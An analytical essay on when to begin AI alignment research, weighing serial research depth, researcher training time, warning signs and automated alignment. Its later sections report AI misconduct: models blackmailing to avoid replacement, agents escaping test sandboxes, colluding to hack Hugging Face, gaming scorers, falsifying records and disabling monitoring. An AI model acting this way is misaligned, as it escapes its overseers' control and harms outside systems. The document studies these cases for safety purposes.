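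If alignment takes 12 years of work that must be done in sequence (s) and 88 researcher-years that can be divided among people (p), ten people need 20.8 years, a hundred need 12.9, and a thousand need 12.1. Adding more people can't bring the time below 12 years. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured s or p for alignment. If s is 2 and p is 98, the total is still 100 researcher-years, but a hundred people can finish in about three years. So Hanson and his critics could agree on how much work alignment takes and still disagree about whether a large effort that starts five years before the deadline would succeed.

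The formula applies when the shared work starts only after the serial work is finished. If both can be done at once, ten people finish the first example in 12 years instead of 20.8, because one of them does the serial part while the other nine do the rest. Adding more people still can't bring the time below 12 years.

Ord was less sure about serial depth, the time needed for research stages that must happen one after another, than about his other reasons for working early. He thought deep, novel research might need many such stages, but the examples he knew from the business literature lasted a couple of years at most. He also couldn't say how this reason compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem. A serial depth of two years was no reason to start in 2014, when AI seemed decades away, but on the shortest forecasts of late 2026, even two years would be too long.

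Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 research agenda, argued in 2022 that alignment research has a much greater serial depth. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, and the other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brought AGI two years closer would leave too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if it also completed all 900 years of the shareable work. Soares was responding to AI researchers who justified their work by saying that it advanced alignment more than it advanced AI. He thought they were making progress on work that many people could share, while using up the time needed for the long pieces, which was scarcer.

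He thought that studying how existing AI systems behave was the easiest work to share, because many people can make observations at once, and that finding the right concepts was the hardest to share. Fields such as analysis and quantum physics, he argued, often built up around slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas but less attached to them, found a better way of seeing the problem. A field that has to go through this three times can't do so in five years. He had also noticed that talented newcomers to alignment usually started their own research programmes rather than speeding up an existing one, and his own attempts to get several leading researchers to work in one direction had failed.

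That last observation is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers may pursue unrelated ideas because they don't know which approach is right, and in that case newcomers improve the chance that somebody finds it. The historical cases are also ambiguous. Einstein had his first idea for general relativity in 1907 and reached the final equations in 1915, which is about eight years, far less than 25. But he relied on geometry that Bernhard Riemann had introduced in 1854, and counting from then, the theory took six decades. Soares's estimate depends on whether someone has already developed the ideas that alignment will rely on, and people working in a field usually can't tell.

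Serial depth also affects whether safety research finishes before capability research. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that building an unfriendly AI probably "requires less serial depth of research" than building a friendly one. Faster economic growth would then favor unfriendly AI, because it adds researchers and computing power but not years. Katja Grace, who later led the survey of AI researchers, objected in *economic growth and parallelization of work* that growth should have the opposite effect. When an economy grows and its population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with a self-driving car, for example, has more time to think. One person can then do in sequence the work that several people would once have shared.

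Grace's argument shows that s is an amount of sequential thinking, and that better tools can fit more of it into a year. But those tools have to speed up the slow steps. A faster computer, for example, does little to help a researcher who needs three years to realise that a concept is wrong.

Some serial steps don't depend on thinking. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a training run consists partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones. Buying more chips allows more runs at once without necessarily shortening any of them. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether a new training method produces an honest model has to wait for the run to finish before using the result to choose the next experiment. Trammell was writing about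 how fast automated research could go, and he found that hardly anyone had studied how well research can be divided among researchers working in parallel. He suggests giving one well-defined problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed period, to see when extra agents start repeating one another's work. Such an experiment could measure the limit for a problem like making training more efficient, but it would be less informative about a problem that nobody can yet define.

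### The years it takes to train a researcher

The n in the formula counts people who already know how to do the work. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb for outstanding work, sometimes called the ten-year rule, suggests such people can't be trained quickly. One participant in the discussion of Dai's post thought scientific training in general was getting longer, because the remaining problems are more specialised and people need more years of study before they can start on them.

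Training time weakens Hanson's view most in the cases that otherwise support it best. In the example with s = 2 and p = 98, ten people need 11.8 years and a hundred need about three. Suppose ten qualified people exist today and a foundation pays for ninety more. If the recruits take two years to train, they are ready just as the shareable work begins, and the hundred still finish in about three years. If they take ten years, the original ten have done most of the work by the time the recruits arrive, and the whole job takes 10.2 years, about nineteen months less than it would have taken without the recruits.

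When s is 12, however, ten years of training cause no delay, because the recruits qualify before there is any work to share among them. The serial part and the training period therefore don't simply add up, and a long stretch of either can be enough to make a late start fail.

Dai made a related point about money. Hanson had recommended saving resources now to have more of them later. A fund can do this by investing, but keeping a researcher out of alignment this year doesn't produce two researchers in ten years. Dai expected plenty of funding once the warning signs were clear, but thought turning it into qualified people would be as hard then as in 2019. Hanson replied that there was nothing to discuss if nobody could move any talent into or out of the field, but talent can move, though more slowly than money.

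Ten years of training is probably more than much of today's alignment work requires. The ten-year rule is about outstanding achievement, and an experienced programmer doesn't need a decade to learn how to test whether a language model lies. The rule applies better to the conceptual work Soares had in mind, where it is also hardest to say what a newcomer should study.

### How hard researchers now think alignment is

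Researchers still use a graph drawn by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, to show how hard aligning a superintelligence might be. At the easy end, the task is like building a steam engine. In the middle it is like the Apollo programme, and at the hard end it is like solving the P versus NP problem, a question about the limits of computation that mathematicians have worked on since 1971.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is relatively easy. He told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that he left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* he argues that AI systems are already starting to do what their users intend, though he is not fully convinced. He reasons that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and so come to understand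 human values in a way that researchers in 2019 didn't know how to teach a machine. He also thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls, because no single new model will be far enough ahead of the rest to take over. He still thought things would go badly if everyone at the AI companies stopped working on alignment.

In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

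Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave some of the evidence for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* that same month. Anthropic tests a model by having a second AI put it in tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent only by harming people. A third AI then grades the model's response. Scores improved a good deal between the models released in May 2025 and those released in September and November. Earlier models would often blackmail people to avoid being replaced, and fairly simple changes to the training data almost eliminated this kind of behaviour. In Cotton-Barratt's model, this part of the problem had a low threshold.

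Jan Leike of Anthropic says alignment research is now "on easy mode", because people can still read what the models produce and judge whether it is good. Once the models do things that nobody understands, researchers will be trying to raise a score on a test they can't inspect and don't fully trust. Anthropic spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise AI on hard tasks with no clear right answer. It made little progress, and Leike says his team doesn't really know why.

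Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, puts more weight on the middle of Olah's scale. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, he agrees that current models are fairly well aligned, but thinks developers have learned almost nothing from them about the hard parts of alignment. The models that misbehaved were easy to catch because they wrote their bad intentions into their visible reasoning. He worries most about training an AI over long periods to achieve things in the world, as a company might to produce an AI chief executive. Such training rewards gathering money and influence, and an AI that acquired its own long-term goals this way would have a reason to pretend to be aligned. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and in late 2025 he still thought developers had barely done any such training.

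Leike and Hubinger agree with Garriga-Alonso about existing models but not about how much those models reveal about later ones. Cotton-Barratt's warning about problems that have one very hard part applies here, because fixing a hundred visible faults may reveal little about how much effort the hidden ones will take.

Evidence from later in 2026 favours caution. In March, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models were also better aligned by several measures, but that the improvement was not enough to match the higher stakes. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the agents kept to one rule they had learned, against manipulating people, but ignored the spirit of others. He says there is no satisfactory theory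 of how a model will extend what it learned in training to new situations, and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI has relied on reading its models' written reasoning to catch problems, and he says this is becoming less dependable. He believes that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

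Garriga-Alonso could fairly answer that the break-in was the kind of survivable failure that developers learn from. But learning from failures takes steps that must happen in order, because developers have to build a model, watch it fail, understand why, and then train another. Anthropic's releases in May, September and November 2025 were about three months apart on average. At that rate, two years would allow eight rounds, and hiring more people wouldn't increase that number tenfold.

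None of these researchers estimates s or p. Dalrymple's figure is a probability of extinction, which also depends on how hard people try and how fast AI arrives. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, thinks effort greatly affects the risk, and that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could cut the risk from misalignment to 7%. OpenAI gave the most definite number of years in July 2023, when Leike worked there. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the company set up a team to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI in four years, by July 2027, mainly by building an AI that could do the research. But this was a target, which a company can set without knowing how hard the problem is.

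### Philosophical problems that might take a century

Dai's own estimate was much longer. In the 2019 discussion he wrote that the safest approaches seemed to require solving several hard philosophical problems, which might take a century or more even if people started at once. Elsewhere he had given consciousness, decision theory and the foundations of mathematics as examples. On that estimate, waiting for a clear ten-year warning would leave far too little time. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected useful work to begin once people could see what the systems looked like. Dai asked why philosophical work couldn't complement practical work.

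Philosophers have argued about consciousness for centuries without settling it, which supports Dai on how long philosophy takes. Whether alignment needs the answers is less clear, and depends on what "alignment" means. An AI that follows its user's instructions and accepts correction doesn't need a theory of consciousness to draft a contract, but an AI deciding the long-term future on everyone's behalf might, because it would have to decide which beings can suffer and how much their suffering counts. Dai's argument is therefore much stronger for Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's original sense than for alignment as most researchers now use the term. Language models learn human values from text, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, because people disagree about these questions and a model that understands people well will have learned the disagreement too.

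When AI seemed a century away, Dai's estimate was a reason to start the philosophy immediately. If AI is five or ten years away, philosophers who start today will have at least ninety years of work left when it arrives. In 2019, Dai already thought the task was long enough to justify looking for approaches that might be equally safe without the philosophy. On a short timeline, anyone who accepts his estimate has to find such an approach or a way to delay AI.

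## The case for waiting, and whether a warning will come

Alignment may take many years, which is a reason to start early, but an early start helps only if the early work is useful. People who start too soon may spend years on the wrong thing. The main argument for waiting is that people will know much more when AI is close, but they would need some warning to know when to start.

### Nearsightedness

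Ord uses the term "nearsightedness" to mean that useful work is harder to choose when the danger is far off. In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, he imagined a researcher who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safe. She might then discover that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work without her, or that regulation mattered more than research. She could not be blamed for failing to foresee this, but she could have achieved more by waiting until the problem was clearer.

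Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He didn't derive the figure, but a few ordinary doubts can produce it. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of addressing the right danger, a 50% chance of taking a useful approach to it, and a 50% chance of finding something that nobody else would have found anyway. Suppose also that later tools would halve the work. (These numbers are invented.) The early project is then worth

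½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16

of a later project whose author no longer has these doubts. Ten years of early work would save only about seven and a half months of later work.

Invested money also grows while a foundation waits, doubling in about 23 years at 3% a year above inflation. If each dollar then buys research that is ten times as useful, the foundation gets twenty times as much for its original money. A supporter of early work has to explain why this advantage isn't real or why something else outweighs it.

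On a short timeline, most of the advantage of waiting disappears. Money invested for two years grows by only 6%, and a researcher in 2026 can already study systems much like the ones that may prove dangerous. Ord's estimate even becomes a reason to do a great deal of research now, because he thought research close to the deadline was worth ten times as much. If AI comes in 2038 or later, researchers today are still somewhat nearsighted, but less than they were in 2014.

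Ord allowed for exceptions even then. Some early research could show whether the danger was credible and which parts of it deserved attention, or make the subject respectable enough for academics to take up. One commenter on his essay added that people who attempt a problem learn things about it that they could not have learned by planning.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson made a broader case for waiting in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. They could have founded a field to study nuclear war, but they would have had nothing useful to say about it. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

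He also doubted that anyone could make an AI safe without knowing its design. Engineers who check a nuclear power station ask what would happen if a pipe burst or a strut broke, and which pairs of failures would be worst. They can foresee accidents that have never happened, but only because they have a particular design to examine. Many technologies also fail on a small scale first. Car makers learned from real crashes, each of which killed only a few people.

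Hanson also did not think AI would need an entirely new kind of control. In 2017 he had pointed out that firms, cities and nations are already far more powerful than any individual, and in some ways smarter. People mostly keep them in check without studying their motives or approving their actions in advance. Victims can sue a firm that harms them, customers can leave it, and governments can punish it. Hanson admitted that these methods sometimes fail, as wars and revolutions show, but he saw no reason for outsiders to start worrying about a firm's internal controls decades before the firm exists.

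He accepted that foom would be an exception. If one small team's AI could outgrow the rest of the world within hours or months, no court or competitor could restrain it, so its original design would have to be safe. But he thought foom unlikely, because progress usually comes in many small steps. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800.

Waiting is more dangerous if AI arrives in one sudden leap than if it arrives through many small steps. Suppose AI is 200 years away on average. If the leap could come at any time, the chance of it coming next year is 1 in 200, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If AI instead requires many small steps, and researchers can tell that they have taken fewer than half of them, the chance of it arriving next year is close to zero.

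But small steps can follow one another quickly. METR found that scores at Anthropic had risen steadily, with no single great leap, but that the rise had become about twice as fast. The locomotive example is a good reason to expect some visible progress before the end, but it is little help in estimating how many months people will have to react.

Hanson's advice also depended heavily on his forecast. He said people should start building a field when the time needed to build it roughly equals the time left until they need it. If training outstanding researchers takes ten years and AI arrives between 2029 and 2038, the time to start was between 2019 and 2028. Someone who agreed with the rest of the interview but expected AI in ten or twenty years should have concluded that the work was already due.

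*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) objects to Hanson's comparison with organisations because people's success in managing groups of other people is weak evidence that they could manage something far more intelligent than any group. A firm also consists of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to prison.

By 2023 Hanson expected the transition to an AI-dominated economy to take roughly a decade, which he thought was "plenty of time" for ordinary testing to reveal alignment problems. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replied that AI companies had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would stop a training run when a model acquired them. Hanson answered that businesses track their revenue closely and would soon notice if customers were leaving. That is a good answer if the AI serves its customers badly, but an AI that served them well while secretly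 pursuing something else would keep revenue up until it was ready to act.

In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson thought that between ten and a hundred people should already be thinking about alignment, partly so that somebody would notice when more were needed. He suggested a tracking system to show when everyone else should begin. He also worried that a large movement would use up the public's patience. Enthusiasts for space colonisation had been saying for fifty years that its time had come, he said, and people might ignore them when it finally did.

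Hanson himself suggested tracking ratings of how automated some 800 kinds of job in the United States are. He had found that the features that predict a job's level of automation had changed little in twenty years, and he thought a break in that pattern might show up in later ratings. But he conceded that such ratings would track the actual effects of AI rather than extreme possibilities. They would not have shown the acceleration inside Anthropic, which came long before most employers had changed how they worked.

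### Dangers that don't need foom

Wei Dai argued in a 2019 post that Hanson was wrong to make his argument depend so much on foom. Dai thought that even if thousands of AI systems improve together and none outgrows the rest, people might lose their property, because the laws that protect it may not survive once AIs are far more capable than the owners. Hanson's comparison with organisations is a partial answer, since powerful firms have not taken everything from the people around them. But those firms need people as workers and customers, and AIs might not need them.

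Dai's next reason was competition. Making an AI's goals safe adds to the cost of designing and running it, and if the first human-level systems are unaligned, aligned ones may never catch up. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a completely uncontrollable AI is useless, so companies will build in some control for their own reasons. But they will probably build in only enough to sell the product, which may fall well short of alignment. Of Dai's reasons, this one most strongly supports starting early, because affordable methods would have to exist by the time companies release those first systems.

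Control could also pass to AIs gradually, over a period that seems long to them and short to us. Hanson accepts that people will probably lose control of the distant future, but says every generation has lost control to its descendants, whose values often differed greatly from its own. Older people have generally been able to live on their savings while others ran the world. He thinks preventing the loss of control would be very hard and perhaps not worth doing. Dai regards a future that human values no longer shape as a disaster, so he and Hanson could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether there is a problem to work on.

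Finally, Dai feared that superintelligent AIs might invent propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments good enough to change what people believe and want, and he didn't know how he would protect his own mind from them. Such persuasion would also weaken the restraints that Hanson relies on, because courts and elections depend on people's judgement.

Without answering these reasons one by one, Hanson replied that AGI wasn't "remotely close" and that slower dangers give people time to respond with more money and better tools. He also distrusted researchers who asked for more funding for their own field. Dai answered that Paul Christiano could earn more elsewhere and was spending his own money on other people's alignment research.

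Dai then quoted Christiano's forecast of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these predictions crazy and offered to bet against them. Neither period has ended, but even Ege Erdil, who defends later dates, gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2040, which is higher than Christiano's figure for roughly the same date.

### Mars and the aliens

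In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody lives on Mars yet, and if settlers ever overcrowd it, they will see the problem coming for decades and know far more about the planet than anyone does now.

Stuart Russell replied that nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars, while companies are spending enormous sums to build more capable AI. He thought a better comparison was planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Settlers could deal with crowding as it built up, but they would need air on the first day. Ng's comparison holds only if alignment problems can also be dealt with as they grow, which is the point in dispute.

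Russell also wrote an article in 2014 with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. People would hardly just tell the aliens to call again when they got here, but the four thought this was more or less how people were treating AI.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky used Russell's example of aliens due to land in thirty years to challenge anyone who wanted to wait. He asked people who proposed doing nothing today for a schedule of which preparations should begin and how many years before the landing, and he thought anyone without one was probably just procrastinating.

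That is a fair demand, but the analogy makes the choice to start early look easier than it was. People who received such a message would know that the aliens existed and roughly when they would land. In 2014 nobody knew when AGI would arrive, or whether it would. The aliens would also change little in thirty years, so anything people learned about them would probably stay true. A researcher studying AI in 2014 couldn't be sure that their findings would apply to the systems of 2044.

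Even with the aliens on their way, people would probably spend the first years building better telescopes, trying to decode the message and deciding who should speak for Earth. Few would try to design a defence against weapons they had never seen. The analogy is a good argument against doing nothing, but it fits quite well with Ord's advice in 2014 to put off most of the specific research and do other kinds of preparation first.

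### Smoke and fire alarms

Anyone who plans to start later needs to know what to wait for. Yudkowsky argued in his essay that no suitable sign would come before AGI itself. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups of three didn't react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Nobody wanted to look panicky, so they all tried to look calm, and each took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

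A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment. Yudkowsky expected many signs that AGI was close, but nothing equivalent to a fire alarm. People would be able to dispute every sign, and those who waited for agreement would wait until it was too late to help much.

Yudkowsky gave examples of experts who failed to see how close they were to succeeding. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that experts who don't yet see how to do something feel much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. This is a problem for Hanson's view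 that experienced AI researchers were the best judges of how far there was left to go.

Yudkowsky also asked a panel of well-known AI experts, who agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One answer was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50–60%, and within months a new method had reached about 70%.

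The historical examples are selective, since Wright and Fermi were both too pessimistic, while the AI researchers of 1956 were far too optimistic. Together, these cases show that experts are bad at judging how far off a breakthrough is, but they don't show that it is usually close. Yudkowsky didn't claim that it was. His argument needed only that nobody could recognise the right moment to start, and experts who err in either direction can't reliably identify it.

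As of 2026, Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, and people can say so in public without looking foolish. Yudkowsky had predicted that heads of major AI laboratories would still be publishing articles against worrying about AGI when only the last piece was missing. If AGI arrives on Hassabis's schedule, Yudkowsky was only partly wrong, because he allowed that the signs might become blatant very near the end. If it arrives around 2040, respectable people will have started talking about it some fifteen years ahead, far more notice than he expected.

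He was right that people wouldn't agree on a sign. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists several proposed signs, including a computer that could win at Go, pass for human in conversation or create art. AI has now done these things without convincing most people that AGI was imminent. The same explainer distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A warning shot shows that AI can be dangerous, but not necessarily how much time is left.

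### The July break-in as a test

Hanson expected problems to appear in real systems before it was too late to deal with them, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest case so far. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, without many of the safeguards on its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out of their supposedly isolated test environments and broke into both OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

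Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned from six days on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In her personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. Instead, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how a program would score their work, so that they could fool it.

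Much of this fits Hanson's expectations. The failure happened in a real system, did limited damage and led to specific repairs. Nobody could have written a useful list of those repairs in 2014, because nobody knew that AI companies would run thousands of language-model agents at once.

It also bears on another of Hanson's arguments. When people told him that a superintelligent AI would hide its growth from its owners, he replied that its superintelligence couldn't explain why the owners had missed the earlier stages. OpenAI missed the earlier stages even though no superintelligence was involved. In late May, a team there saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop.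 In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

By OpenAI's account, the managers who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, so the problem was missing information, not the fear of looking foolish that kept people quiet in the smoke-filled room experiment of 1968. The effect was the same, since some people had seen warning signs for weeks and nobody had stopped the tests.

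OpenAI had already built monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. When it later tried its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Waiting for real systems makes better tools possible, but companies still have to use them.

The incident is also a small test of Hanson's suggestion that friendlier AIs could help people control the others. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join, and a few acted to stop a transfer of private data, but they did not prevent the attack. Others, including at least one that had first objected, kept going after another agent messaged them to continue.

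Cotra's impression is that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were trying to complete their tests, and one commenter on Cotra's post suggested that "rogue agency" was the wrong description for a system trying too hard to finish a task. As Yudkowsky predicted, people who have read the same evidence can still disagree about what it means.

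### Who acted on the warning

Earlier incidents had produced little response. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) reviews the nine months before the break-in. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its software to automate 80–90% of several operations. That winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had broken out of its test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to, but the details were deep in a 244-page document.

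*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July break-in got more attention partly because the companies themselves said it mattered. If so, the public relies on warnings from the companies that have the most to lose by giving them. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

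OpenAI responded fairly quickly. By 26 August it had paused one kind of training for its newest models and put its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost. It also required monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff must now halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

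Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" holds that an institution careless enough to ignore an obvious danger will not suddenly become competent after an accident. OpenAI changed more than that rule would suggest, but the trouble continued. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that in October the company disclosed that agents working inside it had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring.

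Politicians first responded to the attack with letters. On 3 August the leaders of a US House subcommittee called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. A week earlier, Altman had been in Washington to press for the quick release of a model that had taken part in the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

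California sued on 16 November, nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed its role. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta had said that their models also broke into outside systems during testing. That gives OpenAI some defence, but it weakens Hanson's hope that competition will restrain a careless company, since customers who leave OpenAI may find the same problem elsewhere.

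The suit is the kind of restraint Hanson had in mind, though it isn't clear how strong it will prove. California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants the profits from the alleged misconduct and orders that would change how the company works.

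The federal government chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on some. Each company must form a safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, but there is no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). When the accord was signed, the White House was considering whether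 to make it binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

Governments had other reasons to worry about AI, so the break-in does not explain all of this. But the dates give a rough idea of how quickly institutions can react. Waiting for a warning works only if the time between the warning and the deadline is long enough for both the response and the remaining work.

OpenAI took about five weeks to announce its main changes. The six companies will have had more than five months to hire their auditors, and newly hired auditors will not yet have found or fixed anything. If the deadline is Ord's median of 2038, a five-month delay hardly matters, because more than eleven years would remain for the work. If the deadline is the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, the July warning came five to seventeen months before it, and the response will have used between a third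 and all of that time.

Cotra thinks that within about six months of her August post, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. The agents in July were already experimenting with ways to falsify records of their actions, though they were trying to fool a scoring program rather than human investigators. She doubts there will be another warning as clear before it is too late, because later agents could try to deceive the people watching them in the same way.

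## Leaving alignment research to AI systems

If people can't finish alignment research before the deadline, AI systems might finish it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both working towards this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the automated AI researcher the company hopes to have by March 2028 could also do safety and alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says that safety research has to keep pace because AI has begun to help build itself.

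The plan to leave alignment research to AI systems weakens the case for starting early. If AI systems will do more alignment research in six months than people could do in ten years, most of what people do now will add little. The exception is work that lets people rely on the AI systems' research.

### From one trusted model to the next

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the plan in detail in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He focuses on a system that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Following Jan Leike, he calls it an "alignment MVP", short for minimum viable product, the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

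A company would first train a model that is good enough at research and gather reasons to trust its work. It would then run many copies, check their work, and use the results to train a more capable model that is also safe. That model would do the next round of research. People would supervise less as the models improved. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) criticises the version in which people hand over the main responsibility once AI outperforms them at every relevant task.

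Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do alignment research too. So if people can reach superintelligence safely on their own, they can also do it by building the MVP first. They may be able to build the MVP even if they can't align a superintelligence on their own.

That is a good argument for trying, but it doesn't show how much easier the MVP is. Carlsmith believes it is much easier but accepts that others could disagree. He also expects that any AI able to take over the world could do top-level alignment research, so somebody should have a suitable model for at least a short time before humans lose control. The plan depends on how long that period is and whether the company can get honest work out of the model in that time.

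### Fifty thousand researchers for six months

A thousand people working for ten years do 10,000 researcher-years of work. Suppose a company can run 50,000 AI researchers for six months, and each does as much as one person would in that time. They would do 25,000 researcher-years of work, two and a half times as much.

Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty can be used to roughly estimate how much the human work would then add. With the same invented limits on difficulty as before, 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, the people alone have a 50% chance of success, the AI researchers alone have 60%, and both together have 64%. Ten years of human work therefore adds 50 percentage points if the AI labour never arrives, but only about 4 if it does.

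The figure of 50,000 copies is plausible. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At that rate, a company with 1,000 researchers would have the equivalent of 5,700 agents, about a ninth of the 50,000. But this measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless idea counts as much as one that finds something.

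The larger difficulty is that some research steps must follow one another, and 50,000 copies working at human speed still have only six months to complete them. The company might instead use the same computing power to run 5,000 copies at ten times human speed. They would still do 25,000 researcher-years of work, but each copy would have the equivalent of five years to think.

Experiments don't speed up in the same way. Let each round of research need x months for experiments to run and h months of thinking at human speed, and let the AI think k times as fast as a person. The number of rounds that fit into six months is then

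6 / (x + h/k).

Suppose x is 1 and h is 2. Then there is time for two rounds at human speed, five at ten times human speed, and at most six at any speed. The thousand people with ten years have time for 40. The AI researchers would do far more work in total but would have far fewer chances to learn from one result before planning the next.

All of this assumes a fast intelligence explosion. If Ege Erdil is right that one is unlikely in the next few years, AI systems might have ten years to do the research rather than six months, which would allow 100 rounds at ten times human speed. The plan is safest in this case, but people also need it least, because they would have the same ten years to work on alignment themselves.

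### How well AI did research in 2026

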